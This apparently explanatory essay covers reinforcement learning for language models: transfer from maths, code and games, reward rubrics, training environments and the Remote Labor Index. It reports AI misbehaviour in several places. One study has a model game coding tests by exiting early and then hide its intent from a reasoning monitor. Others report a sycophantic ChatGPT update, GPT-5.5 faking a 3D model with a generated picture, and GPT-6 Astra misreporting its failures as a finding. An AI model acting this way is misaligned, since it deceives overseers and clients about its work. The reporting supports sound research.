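AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the search's improved probabilities at every move, so a 300-move game gave it 300 corrections, even if it lost. A language model trained on checkable tasks may write 100,000 tokens before it receives a single score. If the answer is correct, training makes all of its tokens more likely, including those in any mistake the model later corrected.

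Jang imagines two equally good Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it happens to find a better move than usual in one game. A program that learns by copying the winner has about 30,000 moves to learn from, and only one of them contains anything new. With millions of games the useful moves add up, but most of the computation is wasted.

Tree search doesn't suit language well. AlphaZero's formula counts how often the search has tried each move, but Jang points out that a language model will probably never write the same next step twice, which makes the counts useless. It is also easier to judge a Go position before the game is over than to judge an unfinished answer. Jang doesn't rule out that some kind of search will return. He thinks it suits mathematics, where one can back up and try another path, more naturally than a business negotiation. AlphaProof,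 which searches in Lean, is consistent with that view. Language models have also learned to do something similar within a single answer, by giving up on one approach and starting another.

### What reading adds

Like AlphaProof, a language model can't start from random attempts the way AlphaGo Zero did, because random text would almost never solve a maths problem.

Jang's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, puts this in terms of information. Suppose an untrained model must complete "The sky is" and chooses at random among 100,000 fragments. Showing it the word "blue" gives it log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. If it instead guesses and hears only yes or no, each guess gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. At a success rate of 50%, a guess gives it a full bit. If GRPO samples eight tries at a problem, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success. For a model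 that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the chance is below 0.01%.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, makes the model capable enough to learn from practice. DeepSeek's model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before it was trained with rewards.

Pretraining also gives a language model broad knowledge that no game system had. AlphaGo learned only about Go from the human games it imitated, and its input was a 19×19 board. A language model takes in maths problems, contracts and clients' emails all as text, and has learned something about each of them from pretraining. If training on maths makes it check its work more carefully, it can carry that habit over to its work on contracts.

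Researchers disagree about how much of the skill comes from training and how much the model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given a large number of attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at giving good solutions they could already produce.

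In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 from rewarding correct answers. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The training seems to have brought out behaviour the model had already learned in pretraining. Many studies of transfer use Qwen models, so this is a good reason to check their results on a second model family.

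### Does practice on maths help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the comparison needed to support a claim that a trained model's abilities transfer to other tasks. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the other to imitate worked solutions.

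The first copy did better in maths than the imitating copy, scoring 55.7% on the 2024 AIME and 87.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also beat the original model on nearly all the tests that involve little reasoning, such as tests of following instructions. The imitating copy's scores on those tests stayed the same or fell.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and so changes only what affects the result, whereas imitation pushes the model towards someone else's way of writing on every subject.

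*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a more modest result for models trained only on maths. Imitation pushed several non-reasoning skills below their starting level. Reinforcement learning kept the skills in better balance but brought limited gains outside maths, so its main benefit may have been that it did less damage than imitation.

Could any extra training on reasoning problems produce the same gains? *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested this with artificial logic problems. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers improved the model on other tasks. Two control versions with matched amounts of training did not:

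- One model imitated 100,000 correct proofs. It learned to solve the artificial problems but did no better elsewhere.
- Others received rewards that had nothing to do with being correct. Even on the artificial problems they scored 37.4% and 32.2%, against 34.4% before training.

Correct rewards mattered here, unlike in the experiment with random rewards. The two findings are compatible if Qwen already had a useful habit for ordinary maths that almost any training would bring out, but had none for these logic problems.

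Training on maths also helps with programming. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two models on maths alone. The models' scores rose by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, and by 6.8 and 5.8 points on a programming test.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied six areas. They found that the model improved at maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, even when it practised on something else. It improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when it practised on them directly. If that holds generally, practice on maths will help a model with work it hasn't practised mainly when it has already read a lot about that work.

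The variety of tasks also seems to matter. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of further training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned very well for its size. Training on 400 environments, each of which generates problems and adjusts their difficulty, raised the model's average on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. This comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty, because the environments differed from the original training in both. But *RLVE* also varied the number of environments, and training on more of them gave better results on problems the model had not practised.

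*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes transfer as "actively debated" and argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled. It addresses some of the earlier objections by training both a Google Gemma model and a Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems, and by adding 5,000 coding problems in one version to see what a second subject contributes.

These studies are decent evidence that what a model learns from being rewarded for correct answers carries over to related tasks. No game network in the AlphaGo line showed as much transfer. But most of the tests also have exact answers, and a model can improve on all of them without getting better at open-ended work such as writing a market report.

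### Paying for work that has no right answer

To reward general helpfulness, DeepSeek needed examples of better and worse answers. It showed DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, pairs of answers to the same request and asked which was better. It asked four times per pair, shuffling the order of the answers, because models used as judges tend to favour one position. It kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure that the better and worse answers were of similar length overall, because the reward network might otherwise have learned to prefer long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

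One preference score says nothing about what is wrong with an answer. Developers therefore also use rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria with points for each. Experts often write the criteria, and a language model checks them. Here is a made-up rubric for the Portuguese market report, applied to two reports:

| Criterion | Points | Careful report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct import duty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
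| Gives current prices for three rivals | 3 | 0, found only two | 3, invented the third |
| Discusses at least four risks | 2 | 0, covers the two that matter | 2 |
| Bases its recommendation on the evidence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The first report would serve a client better, but training on this rubric would produce more reports like the second. The designer could subtract five points for invented figures, but the judge would have to look up the prices to catch them.

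Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, trained a model on rubrics for medical questions. On HealthBench, that model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning what rubrics tend to reward.

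Models also exploit flaws in scoring that looks exact. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe a model that was learning to write code. It learned that it could end the program early with an exit code that meant success, so the tests never ran. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer showed the intention.

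A model trained on ratings from ordinary users can learn to flatter them, because people often reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, partly using a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The business of building environments

People have to build the environments where models practise. For a programming task, an environment typically contains a copy of a real software project, a description of what to change, and hidden tests that check whether the change works. For office work, it may contain imitations of an email program, a spreadsheet or a shop's website, along with files and a way to score the result.

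In September 2025 TechCrunch described one such task, in which an agent has to buy a pair of socks on Amazon in a simulated web browser. The agent may get lost in the menus or buy too many socks, and the environment has to handle whatever the agent does. One founder compared building such environments to making a very boring video game.

Building these environments is expensive. The Information reported that month that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The start-up Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 salaries to build them. In interviews for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), people in the business told the research institute Epoch AI that a single task mostly cost $200 to $2,000. Developers also hire experts in the work the tasks cover. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more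 than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write requests and build the financial models that a bank would expect in return.

The rules of Go fit in a short program and never need replacing, whereas an environment for office work covers one small part of one job and loses much of its value once models solve it every time. Machines can now make some of the tasks, as a later section describes, but people still have to decide what a good result looks like for office work.

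Jang suggests that an AI agent could practise research inexpensively by trying to build a better Go program. The program's win rate against KataGo would measure the agent's success. To do well, the agent would have to fix bugs, run experiments and predict which ideas will work. Jang hopes those skills would carry over to fields such as biology. He says he doesn't know how to reward an idea like deep learning, which took decades to succeed while most experts thought it was a mistake.

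### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that freelancers were previously paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects with a combined price of $144,000. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include architecture, video, product design, data analysis and web apps. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

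An agent gets the same instructions and files that the client gave the freelancer. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

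| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* reports the first three scores, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the November scores. In 13 months, the best agent's total rose from 6 acceptable projects out of 240 to about 99.

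The Center for AI Safety found that agents on this test succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones. Agents finished some long coding and digital art jobs within minutes, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opens and inspects the files. It set the agent's strictness so that its acceptance rate on four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. The agent was far too lenient with newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%.

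GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom design shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, which agents are still weak at using. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but using its scores as a training reward would reward models for faking their work.

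*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

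Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that need judgement. This is roughly what one would expect if training on checkable tasks mostly improves checkable work, though people also find clear tasks easier. The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and again none met the standard for an employee.

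### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is not proof that practice on maths and code carries over to open-ended work, because too many other things changed at the same time.

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents better equipment. Each had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, a tool for clicking and typing in them, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor where the task needed one. The Center ran each model inside a coding tool made by the model's own developer. It also added a second agent to review the work as a demanding client would and send it back for changes, because the first agent tended to overrate its own work. The Center found that this review improved the results.

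The budgets also differed, with up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. Fable 5 cost more per fragment, so the difference in actual work was smaller than the difference in budget.

In the July results, Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of set-up, which shows that the model matters a great deal. But a new model usually differs from the last in its size, pretraining data and the examples it imitates, as well as its reinforcement learning. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 mentions better coding, reasoning and vision. Better vision can help a model notice that a floor plan is wrong, and the model may have learned to see better from captioned pictures rather than from rewards.

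Some of the reinforcement learning may also have used tasks much closer to the test than maths is. If a developer has spent months building environments for 3D design and video editing, a higher score in those fields shows that practice works, but it is little evidence of transfer from other fields. Progress also varies among tests of finished work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, but notes that Opus 5.5 stayed slightly ahead on two other tests in which a judge rates the product.

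A fair test would start with several copies of one pretrained model and train each with the same amount of computation. One copy would be trained only on maths and code, another on office tasks, and a third on more text. Each copy would then attempt the same freelance projects with the same tools and budget, and human judges would grade the work without knowing which copy did it. The largest developers could afford this experiment, but none has published one.

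## Language models trained by playing games

A language model takes in both games and maths problems as text, so researchers can train it on tic-tac-toe and then give it a maths exam. This directly tests whether the skill it learned from games carries over to other work.

### One model on both sides of the table

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. Kuhn poker is played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip, gets one card and may bet one more chip. In the trading game, players exchange goods such as wood and gold, which each of them values differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

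A single model played both sides, and its instructions specified which player it was. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ended, the winner received +1 and the loser −1, or both received 0 for a draw. Training made everything the winner had written more likely and everything the loser had written less likely. The training included no maths problems and took about 25 hours on eight graphics processors for a model with four billion parameters.

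In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, so a win for that player is weak evidence of good reasoning. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of past results, called a baseline, for each role in each game. If R is the result for a role and b its baseline, then after every game

b ← 0.95 · b + 0.05 · R

A = R − b

and A, the advantage, sets how strongly the model learns from that role's turns. Suppose the first player has been doing well, with a baseline of 0.3, so the second player's baseline is −0.3. If the first player wins again, its baseline rises to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335, and its advantage is 1 − 0.335 = 0.665.

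| Result | First player's advantage | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +0.665 | −0.665 |
| Draw | −0.285 | +0.285 |
| Second player wins | −1.235 | +1.235 |

An upset counts for almost twice as much as the expected result, and a draw counts as a small success for the second player. A single baseline shared by both roles would have neither effect, because each +1 comes with a −1 and the shared average would stay at zero.

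When Liu and colleagues removed the role baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and it would answer with just the word "bet". Its average maths score fell from 35% to 12%. They argue that the uncorrected updates were so noisy that they drove the model into a degenerate way of playing.

### Better exam results

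Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks: six sets of maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
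| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation on all five models. Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the model's win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved exam scores less than self-play, where the opponent improved along with the model.

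The first three models in the table gained 8 to 10.5 points, and the last two gained 2 points or less. The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little practice answering questions. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to write out the steps or give the answer in the required form. The games gave these models practice in both. The last two models had already learned both skills from other training, so they had less to gain.

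Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker uses only three cards and offers very little to learn, so the training probably brought out abilities the model already had. Ordinary further training also brings them out. The game-trained model won an average of 59.5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, three of them new to it, compared with 57.6% for Qwen's own instruction-trained version and 18.7% for the base model.

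To look for specific habits that had carried over, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. It calculated expected values, such as the average cost of calling a bet, in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is unsurprising because few maths problems call for it. Working through cases could plausibly have transferred from poker to maths, but it is also a standard technique in the maths texts that the model had read, so its presence in the solutions doesn't prove that it came from poker.

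### A second run and a diagnosis

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got a smaller improvement than the 10.5 points SPIRAL reported. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose 4.4 points, from 33.1% to 37.5%. Half of that gain came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. On one of the school contests, the score fell from 50% to 45%. Some of these tests have so few questions that luck affects the scores, and SPIRAL's own figures average 32 attempts at each contest question. Even so, the size of the effect depends on the details of the run.

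Feng and colleagues propose two reasons why habits learned in games often fail to transfer:

1. The habits are tied to the game. "King beats Queen" wins at poker and is useless elsewhere, while "list the cases and compute the expected value of each" works for many problems. A reward for winning reinforces both equally.
2. The setting stays the same throughout a game. A player can win with similar shallow remarks on every turn, whereas in a maths problem each result changes what has to be done next.

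Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read the reasoning and produce two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. The new advantage is

A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

The second player's surprise win at tic-tac-toe has an advantage of 1.235. If the player relied on a rule of thumb about corners and repeated it every turn, φ might be 0 and ψ might be −1. The advantage would then fall to −0.2, and the model would learn to avoid this reasoning even though it won. If the reasoning were systematic and kept developing, φ and ψ could both be 1, and the advantage would rise to 1.435.

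With both scores, the average on the eight benchmarks was 43.3%, compared with 40.8% without ψ. This is only moderate support for the diagnosis. Feng and colleagues compared five weights for ψ on the same benchmarks they used to report their results and adopted the best, 0.2, which tends to overstate the method's benefit. The method also loses part of self-play's appeal, because the reward no longer depends only on the result of the game. A language model also grades the reasoning against a description, written by people, of what they think good reasoning looks like.

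### Twenty-six new games

A model that trains on three simple games soon runs out of things to learn. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two competent players always draw. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran self-play on SPIRAL's games and saw the share of draws rise from roughly 10% to between 25% and 31%. They wanted far more games without writing each one by hand.

Three game templates cover placing marks on a grid, betting on cards and trading goods. Each template's fixed code gives out the rewards and shows each player only what it may see. GPT-5 first designed a game in words, then wrote the few functions that set it apart from other games built on the same template. In one of the resulting card games, the hand with the higher middle card wins. In one of the board games, a player captures an enemy stone by placing stones on both sides of it.

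A generated game can run without errors and still not be the game that its rules describe. Li and colleagues used several checks:

- They played the same moves in two versions of a game from the same random starting point. Renaming the marks on the board must leave the result unchanged. Swapping the opponent's hidden cards must not change what a player sees before the cards are revealed.
- Simple programs played each game for their own benefit. At least a quarter of the games had to end in a win, and in trading games the players had to trade.
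- A second language model wrote its own version from the same rules without seeing the first. If the two versions ever disagreed about a result, the game was out.
- A game that always gave the same results as an existing one counted as a duplicate.

The researchers tested the checks by planting 30 faults in SPIRAL's three games, and the checks caught all of them. Only the comparison with a second version caught a program that consistently declared the wrong winner, because such a game still runs smoothly and its rewards still add up to zero. Someone had to design the second check after noticing that an early trading game had passed all the others even though sensible players would never trade in it, so every game was a draw.

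GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 of them entered the collection. Varying the rules, board size and notation of these and the three original games produced 336 variants. Li and colleagues compared ten of the new games with their descriptions by hand and found that eight matched exactly. In one of the other two, a rounding step changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

### What came from the teacher

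Li and colleagues trained their models in two stages. Each model first imitated a teacher, Qwen3-32B, which had played the games against itself and written out its reasoning. The model then learned from its own self-play.

SPIRAL's baselines work poorly with hundreds of variants, since a running average is unreliable when the model has played a variant only twice. The new method, CRAB, has the model play each chosen variant five times. The baseline for each game is the average of two numbers, the mean result of the other four games and a prediction based on features such as board size. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win has an advantage of 0.7. CRAB also subtracts half of an estimate of how good the player's position is, so a move made from a bad position earns extra credit if the player goes on to win.

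Thirteen benchmarks tested maths, knowledge, logic and the ability to keep track of objects. All the copies of Qwen3-4B-Base in this table that learned by imitation had the same teacher, and those that saw the teacher's reasoning trained on the same amount of text.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's moves in the new games, with its reasoning removed | 28.8% |
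| Imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on the larger collection of games | 62.5% |
| … followed by self-play with SPIRAL's baselines | 62.7% |
| … followed by self-play with CRAB instead | 64.9% |

The whole process added 19.4 points, 17 of which came from imitating a teacher eight times the model's size. Most of those 17 had little to do with games, because imitating the same teacher on logic and maths problems added 15.3. The new games added another 1.7 points, and self-play added 2.4. The self-play figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from a selected point in training, while the imitation scores come from the end. But the gain is probably real, because the self-play model scored above its starting level all seven times the researchers tested it during training.

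The second row of the table shows that the moves themselves teach nothing useful. When trained without the teacher's reasoning, the model learned to answer immediately and did so on 99.9% of the exam questions. Three other models trained in the same way often answered exam questions with something that looked like a game move.

Li and colleagues argue that games have a further advantage because they can keep supplying rewards after the imitation stage, whereas ordinary problems are no longer useful. They overlook reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which could have used the same problems because their answers were known. Comparing this method with self-play would have shown more clearly what games contribute.

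On one of the four models they tested, ordinary problems were clearly better:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary problems | Larger game collection | Games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |

Mistral-Nemo scored slightly worse, at 42.7%, after imitating play in SPIRAL's three games. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 32.2% to 20.1% after it imitated play in the larger collection of games. Mistral-Nemo was the weakest of the four models to begin with, which would fit the idea that games mainly bring out what a model already knows, but a single case can't establish that.

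Training on more kinds of game improved performance. With the number of recorded games held constant, copies of Qwen3-4B-Base trained to imitate play from 4 kinds of game averaged 59.1%, while those trained on 23 kinds averaged 63.5%. Adding recordings of the same kinds of game helped only up to about 1,000 recordings. *RLVE* had found a similar benefit from training on more kinds of environment.

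The trained model was not especially good at the games themselves. It won 42.5% of short series on unfamiliar variants against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size with ordinary further training.

### Games compared with maths and code

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) directly compared practice on games with practice on other subjects. They rewrote hundreds of puzzles and arcade games as grids of text characters, with a key explaining each symbol. One copy of Qwen3.5-4B then learned 100 of these tasks by reinforcement learning, playing about 100,000 games in all, while other copies practised either maths or code.

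The researchers tested every copy on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems with checkable answers. The game-trained copy scored 63.5%, higher than the original model and the copies trained on maths and code. This is good evidence that training on games can improve a model's performance beyond those games. It doesn't establish that games are better training material in general, because some Reasoning Gym problems are themselves small games, and a different test might favour maths or code.

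The effect has also appeared in a model that takes in images. In a 2025 project called ViGaL, Yunfei Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train such a model on arcade games. According to Creus Castanyer and colleagues, it then did better on MathVista, which has maths questions about diagrams and charts, and on MMMU, which has university-level questions with pictures. Both tests are exams, so these gains don't show that the model improved at open-ended tasks. The model practised without an opponent and without maths problems, so neither self-play nor written games seem to be necessary for the effect.

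### Rewards that carry no information

Most of these results come from Qwen models, and even random rewards can bring out maths ability that these models already have. Higher maths scores after playing poker may therefore be weak evidence that poker itself helped.

Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. The model won often without having to reason well, and its performance collapsed. So rewards from just any game are not enough. But good moves still win more often than bad ones against a random opponent, so this did not fully test random rewards. A closer test would be to play the games normally and then decide the winner by a coin toss.

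Self-play also improved models outside the Qwen family, but only Octothinker, which derives from Meta's Llama, gained nearly as much as the Qwen base models. Octothinker gained 8 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2. Among models first trained to imitate a teacher, Mistral-Nemo gained 0.9 points and GLM-4 gained 0.3, compared with 2.4 and 2.8 for the two Qwen models.

The GlyphBench comparison avoids much of the problem because all its copies started from the same Qwen model. If that model had a hidden ability that any training would release, the copies trained on maths and code should have improved as well.

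### Household tasks and web shopping

In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to practical work than exam questions, which come with all the necessary information and have one short answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each on one of three single-player puzzles: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares; Minesweeper; and Rush Hour, in which the player slides cars aside to free one of them.

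They then tested the copies, without further training, in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks described in text. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. Both require the agent to take a series of actions and find out things it was not told.

| Training | Success in the puzzles | Household tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
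| Win or loss only, GRPO | 44.9% | 27.2% | 17.5% |
| Win or loss only, GSPO | 41.9% | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| Win or loss only, DAPO | 44.7% | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| Win or loss, plus a score for every move | 62.1% | 37.9% | 22.7% |

GSPO and DAPO are closely related to GRPO. Models trained with any of the three became much better at the puzzles but, on average, no better at the practical tasks, which were the tests least like an exam. This is the clearest failure of transfer among these experiments.

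The last row shows the results of training with more informative feedback. For each puzzle, the researchers supplied a solver, a program that computes how many moves a perfect player would still need. A move's score is the number of moves needed before it minus the number needed after it. If a Sokoban position is 12 moves from the end, a good push scores 12 − 11 = 1 and a wasted step scores 0. A push that traps a box in a corner makes the puzzle unsolvable and scores −12. A formula then compresses large values, turning −12 into about −3.2, so that a few such moves don't dominate the training.

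The solver gives a language model feedback on every move, as AlphaGo Zero's search did for its network. The model may learn a more general habit from this feedback, such as checking whether an action can be undone. That explanation is speculative, but the comparison with the DAPO copies shows that the extra feedback helped, because those copies had the same starting model, puzzles and final reward. In Rush Hour, a neural network trained to judge positions worked almost as well as the exact solver.

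The scores also depended on the choice of game. With GRPO, training on Sokoban slightly improved both practical scores, to 31.5% and 20.4%, while training on Minesweeper lowered them to 22.3% and 14.0%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that an earlier study, *lmgame-Bench*, also found better results in WebShop after training on Sokoban or Tetris.

Finding the right product in WebShop is much like buying socks on a simulated website, and a program can score it. It is still very different from advising a bicycle maker on Portugal. Real freelance projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, would be a more informative test, but probably not for models of this size. Even the leading agents of October 2025 failed nearly all of those projects, so a model with four billion parameters would probably do no better, with or without training on games.

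## Agents trained across many virtual worlds

The language models in the previous section practised on a few hundred small games at most. Other researchers have trained agents in a much greater variety of worlds. They reason that an agent can't memorise millions of different worlds, so it has to learn skills that also work in a world it has never seen.

### Billions of tasks from a few building blocks

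DeepMind built a three-dimensional environment called XLand to test this idea. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), an XLand task combines a game, which sets the goal, with a world to play it in and sometimes other players. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules that turn some objects into others, which made more than 10⁴⁰ tasks possible. Their program builds a single-player task roughly like this:

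1. It picks a goal at random, such as holding a black cube.
2. It adds a chain of one to four rules that lead to the goal. For example, a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid might vanish when they touch and leave a black cube.
3. It puts the objects needed for the first rule into the world, along with up to ten irrelevant ones.
4. It adds dead ends. If the pyramid touches a yellow cube first, both might turn into a useless wall, and the player can no longer reach the goal.
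5. It hides some of the rules from the player.

The agent earns reward for every moment the goal holds, so it earns more by reaching it sooner. The researchers combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. All the tasks use the same four shapes, three colours and handful of relations, such as "near" and "touching".

### Working out hidden rules in a few tries

The agent, AdA, gets several tries at each task, and each try lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting state between tries, but AdA keeps its memory of what happened. In training, an action that gains nothing on the first try still gets credit for the reward it makes possible on later ones, so AdA learns to experiment early. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training produces a network that can learn quickly by trial and error. Once training ends, the network's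 adjustable numbers stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change.

Like MuZero, AdA trains its network to predict rewards, values and good actions a few steps ahead, but it acts without tree search. Training took five weeks on 64 TPUs.

In one test task, AdA had to hold a black cube that did not exist yet. One hidden rule would create the cube, and another would destroy the objects needed to make it. With only one or two tries, AdA tested different pairs of objects and sometimes triggered the destructive rule. With more tries, it went straight to the right pair. By the eighth try, it scored nearly as well as a copy given extra training on the test tasks.

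Bauer and colleagues also had 100 people play 30 hand-made tasks, after 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. AdA and the human players improved at a similar rate from one try to the next. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because some people complained of a slow connection.

AdA failed one of the hand-made tasks that people could solve, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly practised them. It could handle a huge range of unfamiliar tasks, but they were all made from familiar parts.

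### Choosing tasks by regret

Most random tasks are useless for training because the agent either solves them already or has no chance of solving them. One remedy is to choose tasks with high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's own. Regret is zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for impossible tasks, where no agent could score higher.

The difficulty is that the best achievable score is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together:

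- The **protagonist** is the agent that the researchers actually want to train.
- The **antagonist** attempts the same tasks as the protagonist and tries to beat its score.
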